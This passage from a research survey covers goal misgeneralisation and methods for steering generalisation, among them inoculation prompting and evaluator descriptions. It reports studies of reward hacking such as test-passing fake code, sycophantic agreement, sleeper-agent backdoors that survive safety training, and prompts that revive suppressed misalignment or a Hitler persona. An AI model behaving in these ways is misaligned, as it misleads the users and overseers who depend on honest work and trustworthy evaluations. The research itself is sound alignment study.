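But a behaviour that has disappeared from a model's answers may be easy to bring back. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned models on film reviews of one sentiment, trained them on something else, and then returned to the first sentiment. The longer the first stage had been, the faster the models relearnt that sentiment. The paper reports the same effect for emergent misalignment, where a few steps of malicious fine-tuning restored the full misbehaviour in a realigned model. The earlier training still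 affected how the realigned model learned, even though it no longer showed in the model's answers.

Developers who want to choose between several training runs need less compute if they repeat only the fine-tuning, but all the fine-tuned copies will share any limitation that comes from pre-training.

### The gap between these experiments and goals

None of these experiments measures which goal a highly capable model has learnt. McCoy and colleagues tested a rule about sentences, and Yang and Park tested a skill in geometry. The *Alignment Pretraining* questions come closer because they cover deception and the pursuit of power, but each one asks the model to choose between two written actions. The paper describes these choices as signs of a propensity, and its models were too weak for long, realistic tasks with tools. A model might choose the good action because it has learnt what an AI assistant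 is supposed to say.

Studies of larger models also have too few runs to reveal unusual results. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports three seeds for models with 3 billion parameters. Training on artificial sequences before ordinary text raised average test scores by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, so its effect on general performance was stable. Its effect on a grammar test, however, varied from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a single run could have suggested that it either harmed or helped grammar.

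Detecting rare outcomes takes many more runs. In Yang and Park's experiment, 15 of 278 models, or 5.4%, reached 30% on the mixed groups. At that rate, a study with three runs would miss such a model about 85% of the time, and a study with ten would miss it about 57% of the time. If a dangerous goal arose as rarely, a few runs without it would be weak evidence that the training process was safe. Each *Alignment Pretraining* run took about 20,000 hours on a high-end processor, so 100 runs would take about two million hours, even though the researchers place these models well behind the frontier.

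Even perfect agreement between many runs would not show that the models had learnt the intended goal. All 100 of McCoy and colleagues' BERT copies gave the same verdict on most of the familiar examples, but on 526 of the 9,815 familiar examples every copy was wrong by the dataset's labels. The researchers could find these errors because the examples had labels. On a question that nobody can answer, they could not tell a mistake shared by every run from agreement on the truth.

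## Changing data and prompts to steer generalisation

To make the intended result more likely, developers have to change the training, because repeating a run only shows how much the result varies. They can add examples that separate the intended rule from a proxy, have a network learn several rules and then choose one, or reword the prompts so that the model learns something different from the same labels. Some of these methods need a few labels from new situations, but none requires labels for the whole unlabelled domain.

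### More varied training cases

If a proxy and the intended goal coincide in every training example, the most direct remedy is to add examples where they differ. Moving the coin in 2% of CoinRun levels made agents pursue it far more often. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that when they placed the coin at random within the rightmost 20% of each training level, the agent learnt to collect it anywhere in the level.

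A little variation does not always help this much. Agents in the cheese maze still relied on the corner after training on slightly varied examples. How widely the examples must vary depends on the task, and developers can only find out by testing the agent in situations where they know the right answer.

Useful examples may also be rare. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses an automated adversary to choose training levels with high regret, which is the gap between the best possible score and the agent's score. An agent that always runs to the corner has almost no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it isn't, so the adversary keeps picking levels where the cheese is somewhere else. In one maze game, this prevented misgeneralisation when only 1% of the available levels separated the cheese from the corner, whereas sampling levels at random did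 not. But the adversary has to estimate the best possible score, and with one estimation method in the keys-and-chests game, it did not favour the useful levels.

Varied examples can teach a model to ignore shortcuts in general. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) took two models that answer questions about pictures and trained them on examples where a common association misleads, such as an object in an unusual setting. Training on more kinds of misleading association made the models more accurate on kinds they had not been trained on, but less accurate on ordinary pictures, perhaps because the shortcuts had been helping there.

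All these experiments rely on correct rewards or labels for the added examples. Developers can move the coin because they know the agent should still collect it, but they cannot add correctly labelled code snippets with bugs too subtle for anyone to find. They may also fail to vary something important because they did not realise it could change. With language models, invented scenarios about high-stakes decisions may look artificial, and a model could learn to behave well only in scenarios that look like tests.

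### Learning several rules from the same labels

Ordinary training returns one of the many rules that fit the labels. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, instead train a network to learn several such rules and choose between them afterwards. Suppose the labelled pictures show cows on grass and camels on sand. One rule could sort them by animal and another by background. Some of the developers' unlabelled pictures show cows on sand, which the two rules would label differently.

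The network has a shared body and several "heads", each of which gives its own answer. Training minimises

$$\sum_i \text{label loss}(f_i)+\lambda_1\sum_{i\neq j} I(f_i,f_j)+\lambda_2\sum_i R(f_i),$$

where $f_i$ is head $i$ and the $\lambda$s set how much each penalty counts. The first term makes every head fit the labels. $I$ is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the unlabelled pictures, or how much one head's answer reveals about the other's. $R$ discourages a head from giving nearly every unlabelled picture the same answer.

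Simply rewarding disagreement would not work as well. Suppose there are 100 unlabelled pictures, 25 for each combination of animal and background. A head that reverses every answer of the animal head disagrees with it on all 100, but still relies on the animal. The two heads have the highest possible mutual information, because each head's answer can be predicted exactly from the other's. The background head disagrees with the animal head on only 50 pictures, but their mutual information is zero, because knowing one head's answer doesn't help predict the other's.

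Once the heads have separated, the developers label a few of the unlabelled pictures on which the heads disagree most, and keep the head that does best on them. Lee and colleagues tested this on pictures of birds where, in training, every waterbird was on water and every landbird on land. They measured accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background a model handled worst. With 16 labels for choosing a head, their method reached 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for two networks trained separately in the ordinary way. Networks trained separately tend to learn the same easy rule, so choosing between them helps little.

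The method also worked on a large medical dataset. A model trained with it to recognise tumours in images from some hospitals was right 90.4% of the time on images from a new hospital, compared with 86.7% for the best other method tested. The method was less successful on photographs of faces, where its accuracy on the worst group was 55%. An existing method reached 81% if developers could tune it with labels for the distracting feature, but 41% if they could not.

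Developers can sometimes choose a head without new labels. Lee and colleagues combined pictures of handwritten digits and vehicles so that either part predicted the training label. They mapped the regions of a picture that influenced each head and found that one head used the digit and the other used the vehicle. They knew that the vehicle was the intended feature, so they needed only one training picture to choose between the heads. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) describes a related method that trains a set of models to fit the labels but differ as much as possible on unlabelled cases.

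If the same method could separate an honest reporter from an evaluation simulator, developers might need only a few hard questions with known answers to choose between them. But the mutual information penalty may prevent the method from finding that pair. Suppose 100 of 10,000 unlabelled code snippets contain a subtle bug that the engineer would miss. The honest reporter and the simulator give the same answers on the other 9,900, so the answers of one largely predict those of the other. The penalty would favour two rules whose answers are less closely related, even if neither rule was honest. The method also has only two heads, and neither is guaranteed to learn the intended rule.

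### Concept extrapolation

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) apply a similar idea to goals. They call it concept extrapolation, meaning that an agent extends the concepts it learnt in training to new situations. Their agent trained on the usual CoinRun levels, then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without receiving rewards. An algorithm compared what the agent saw in these levels with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training, and produced two possible goals: reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin.

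A "prudent" version of the agent pursued the average of both goals. In another version, a person looked at two pictures, each showing a situation that would score highly under a different goal, and picked the one that showed success. The agent then trained further in the new levels, using the goal that matched the chosen picture as its reward.

| Agent | New levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
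| Moves or jumps right at random | 55.50% |
| Ordinary trained agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent agent | 65.42% |
| Agent whose goal a person chose | 71.70% |

The ordinary agent did only 3.63 percentage points better than one whose only goal was to go right, and the researchers saw it jumping against the end wall with the coin behind it. The agent whose goal a person had chosen turned back for the coin, but still missed it in over a quarter of levels. There is no score for an agent trained on the true reward in the same levels, so it is hard to tell how many of those misses were due to a lack of skill.

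These results come from the developers of the algorithm, which is owned by the company Aligned AI. Because it is proprietary, other researchers cannot easily repeat the experiment, and no independent test seems to have been published. The company also demonstrated the algorithm on pictures in which every smiling face had a red bar under it and every frowning face had a blue one. The algorithm separated expression from colour, although colour is a much simpler feature. This is encouraging evidence that a simple proxy need not completely hide the intended concept. However, the alternative concepts were obvious in both demonstrations, so they do not show that the algorithm would find the right pair of concepts in other cases.

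Both ways of using the two goals depend on features of CoinRun. First, a prudent agent can pursue both goals by getting the coin and then running to the end. A question answerer cannot call the same snippet both correct and faulty, so it could at best decline to answer. Second, a person can easily recognise a picture of an agent getting a coin. If the goals were instead "give the true answer" and "give the answer people would believe", the examples that distinguish them would be the ones people get wrong.

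A more capable agent might notice the ambiguity and ask its developers which goal they meant. But it would ask only if it already aimed to follow their intentions. An agent whose goal was to run right could understand the ambiguity and still have no reason to ask about it.

### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Inoculation prompting changes the training prompts but not the answers. Suppose a set of answers teaches a model a useful skill along with a bad habit. The developers add a request for the bad habit to each training prompt, fine-tune the model as usual, and leave the request out when they use the model.

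In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on maths answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters, and it learnt both habits. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts, the model later answered other questions in English, but often still in capitals. When they asked for capitals instead, it learnt to answer in Spanish with hardly any capitalisation.

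They propose that the instruction makes the habit less surprising, so training changes the model less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model would give a Spanish answer with a probability of 1%. Its loss on that answer is $-\ln 0.01\approx4.6$, and training pushes hard to reduce it. If the instruction raises the probability to 99%, the loss is only about 0.01. This resembles gradient starvation, except that the developers supply the competing explanation on purpose. The prompt doesn't account for the capitals, so the model still has to learn to write in capitals.

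An experiment with invented associations supports this account. The researchers first taught a model that an assistant called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob writes in Spanish. Prompts that relied on such an association worked as inoculations only after the model had learnt it.

A single prompt, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, including insecure code and reward hacking. The models still learnt the narrow behaviour in the data. A similarly worded prompt that did not mention any flaw in the code had no such effect, so the meaning of the prompt matters.

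In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a model on programming answers that passed the one test shown but did not solve the problem. For example, a function for adding numbers might always return 5 because the test was 2 + 3. When the training prompts included an instruction to write code that passed only that test, the model learnt less of this cheating and solved more problems correctly. Under two of the four instructions they tried, it did better than before training, even though every training answer was a cheat. The model could still learn from these answers how to write valid code and follow a request.

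They also tried the method on data whose labels were correct but ambiguous. In a set of maths exercises, the user always proposed a correct answer, and the model learnt to praise the user and confirm the answer. "Agree with the user" therefore fitted the data as well as "say what is true". Stating in the training prompts that the user's solution was correct made the model less likely to agree with wrong solutions later. This ambiguity is similar to the one between an evaluation simulator and an honest reporter, although anyone can check these exercises.

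The wording can matter a great deal. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond". Developers can compare prompts before training by measuring how strongly each one brings out the unwanted behaviour, since the stronger ones tend to inoculate better. This comparison worked well in one of the five cases the researchers examined, worked moderately in three, and failed in one where the model did not yet follow instructions. Early results also suggested that the protection may weaken with longer training.

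Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional misalignment* that inoculation prompting reduced the wider misalignment by 75% to 90% in Anthropic's study of reward hacking in its own production training, and that Anthropic has begun using the technique to train Claude. The 75% to 90% reduction was measured in tests without the instruction the model had seen in training, and including that instruction can bring the misaligned behaviour back.

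### Prompts that undo the inoculation

Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included 90 questions answered with details from Adolf Hitler's life, such as his favourite composer. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same unusual format as those 90. Most copies inoculated with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" almost never did so, but the rate rose to nearly 100% when the researchers put the instruction back in the prompt. Even telling these copies never to adopt unexpected characters often triggered the persona.

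Some triggers look harmless. Models inoculated against insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt gave misaligned answers when told "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", though the same sentence had no such effect on the original model. Results also varied between training runs. With the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", some copies never claimed to be Hitler and others did so up to 90% of the time. A differently worded inoculation prompt suppressed the Hitler persona in every run, and only prompts very similar to that one brought it back.

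These findings also qualify the result of the control experiment, where having users ask for insecure code to teach a class had seemed to cause almost no broad misalignment. When Dubiński and colleagues added a similar classroom framing to the test questions, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, but GPT-4o did so only 0.3% of the time.

Training a model on its own answers helps reduce the misalignment that returns with the inoculation prompt. After GPT-4.1 was trained on deliberately false answers to trivia questions, restoring the prompt produced misaligned answers 11.6% of the time if GPT-4.1 had written the training answers and 21.6% if another model had. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced it. Anthropic's production training has both features, which may partly explain its better results. Dubiński and colleagues add that cheating on a test may be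 less strongly associated with malice than insecure code is, which would make it easier to explain away.

Researchers can predict some of the prompts that trigger a behaviour again after inoculation prompting. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that a prompt brings back more of the behaviour when the model's internal activity resembles its activity under the inoculation prompt. This similarity predicts a trigger's strength better than similarity in wording does. Triggers remain when inoculation is moved to midtraining. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word to mark the unsafe material, and every test prompt containing that word increased misalignment. Telling the model that the word did not apply often had the same effect.

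*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests a possible repair, which is to restore the inoculation prompt and train the model to give the answers it would have given without the prompt. This targets a trigger that developers know about, but the protection may not generalise to unrelated or opposite prompts.

### Describing the evaluator

Inoculation is meant to stop a model from carrying a bad habit into ordinary use. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, by Harris, Corra and colleagues, aims to teach a model how its behaviour should change as evaluation improves. Developers could then ask for answers suited to a better evaluator than any used in training. The paper tests this on two tasks.

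In the test of political even-handedness, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on answers written from four political viewpoints, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. Each training prompt named the answer's viewpoint. They then asked for "unbiased" answers, a label that had not appeared in training. The model was even-handed in 64.8% of cases, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without labels and 49.4% for one trained with shuffled labels. It also refused less often.

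However, the original model scored 82.0% without any of this training, so the labels recovered a little under half of the even-handedness that the biased data had removed. A developer would have done better to leave the data out unless the model learned something else of value from it. The original model did refuse more often, at 8.7% compared with 0.5%. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers, and it may have favoured those written in the style of the training data, which came from a closely related model, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

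In the other task, Qwen2.5-7B had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point, while agreeing with it earned $s$ points, where $s$ measured how suggestible the evaluator was. In training, $s$ was between 0.5 and 1.5, and the prompt described the evaluator's suggestibility. In the final test, the prompt described an evaluator who was not suggestible at all.

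| Training | Wrong sums accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No description of the evaluator | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Shuffled descriptions | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct descriptions | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The averages don't show how much the runs differed. Six of the nine random seeds produced models that followed the description well, but the models from the other three kept agreeing with users much as the original model had. A developer who could check the sums would discard those three, but it would be much harder to tell which runs had learnt the intended rule if nobody could check the answers.

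The descriptions helped because the reward for accepting a wrong sum depends on $s$. If $s$ is spread evenly over its range, accepting a wrong sum earns 1 point on average, the same as rejecting it, so a model without information about $s$ scores the same on average whichever answer it gives. With that information, it scores highest by rejecting wrong sums when $s$ is below 1 and accepting them when $s$ is above 1.

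This also makes the test easier than the problem it represents. Training had already rewarded truthful answers for every $s$ between 0.5 and 1, so the model only had to keep giving them at $s = 0$. In the political task, "unbiased" is a familiar word and lies between the viewpoints in the training data. For code with subtle bugs, however, an ideal evaluator would reward answers that no evaluator in training had rewarded. The experiments show that small models can use a description of the evaluator, but they do not test whether models can extrapolate in this way.

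### When evaluators reward the wrong conduct

One objection to all this work is that improving how models generalise from labels may be less urgent than improving the labels. Evaluators often reward flattery and cheating even on tasks that someone could judge correctly with more care.

The objection is strongest against methods that search for several rules that fit the same labels, because wrong labels can exclude the intended rule. If an engineer overlooks 40 of the 50 time-zone errors in a training set, a head that detects all 50 fits the labels worse than one that misses the same 40. Varying the examples has the same weakness, because moving the coin to more places will not help if the game rewards the agent for reaching the wall.

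Inoculation and descriptions of the evaluator are designed for flawed labels, and the programming experiment shows that a model can learn something useful even when every answer is a cheat. But the developers have to know about the flaw. Wichers and colleagues acknowledge that developers cannot write a prompt asking for a behaviour they have not thought of. For example, developers could mention the time-zone errors in a prompt only if they knew that the engineer overlooked them.

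General warnings may cover some unknown flaws. The "malicious, evil assistant" prompt worked for insecure code and for a dataset of odd but harmless tastes in art, so it did not have to describe the data accurately. But a careful engineer's blind spots are not malicious, and it is unclear what general description would cover them. Shuffled descriptions gave no benefit in either test of evaluator labels, so a vague or mistaken description of the evaluator may not help much.

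Developers who know about a flaw in the data could also fix it, which is usually safer because a corrected label does not leave behind a trigger for the flawed behaviour. Changing the prompts makes more sense when fixing the labels would be too expensive, or when discarding the flawed examples would leave the model without a skill it needs.

### Whether late corrections are shallow

Hebbar and Hubinger's worry about shallow patches applies to any correction made after a model has formed its main concepts and goals. The model might learn to behave well in situations like those the correction covered and keep its earlier tendencies elsewhere. Intervening earlier, during pre-training, is one way researchers have tried to avoid this, with mixed results so far.

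Anthropic's reward-hacking study gives some of the best evidence for the worry. Dubiński and colleagues recount that, after safety training on chat, as much as 70% of the misalignment remained on some tests where the model had to act on its own. They also describe Hubinger and colleagues' 2024 work on "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. In some conditions, that behaviour survived further fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training against adversarial prompts.

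Their own experiment on late correction had a milder result. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. Afterwards it gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but about 0.4% of its answers were misaligned when a prompt asked it to format them as code. In the original work on emergent misalignment, without later correction, code-like prompts had raised the rate from 20% to 65%. The tests may not be identical, but the difference is so large that the conversations must have removed most of the misbehaviour as well as hiding some of it.

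Mixing the good examples in from the start worked less well. When insecure code made up 20% of a single training set and harmless conversations made up the rest, GPT-4o again behaved well on ordinary questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned under the code-formatting prompt. The mixture may have taught the model a conditional rule. It saw bad conduct in code and good conduct in conversation throughout training, so it could fit both by behaving differently in each. A dataset of recipes in which only the fish recipes contained poison had a similar effect. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to 8.7% of requests from a user bored on a fishing trip, but to none from a user bored on a road trip.

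This suggests that a correction, early or late, can be shallow because it covers too few contexts. Developers could extend it to code, fishing and any other context they suspect, but they found these triggers because they knew what was in the bad training data. If an evaluator makes mistakes that nobody notices, a model trained on its judgements could have similar triggers, and nobody would know which contexts to test.
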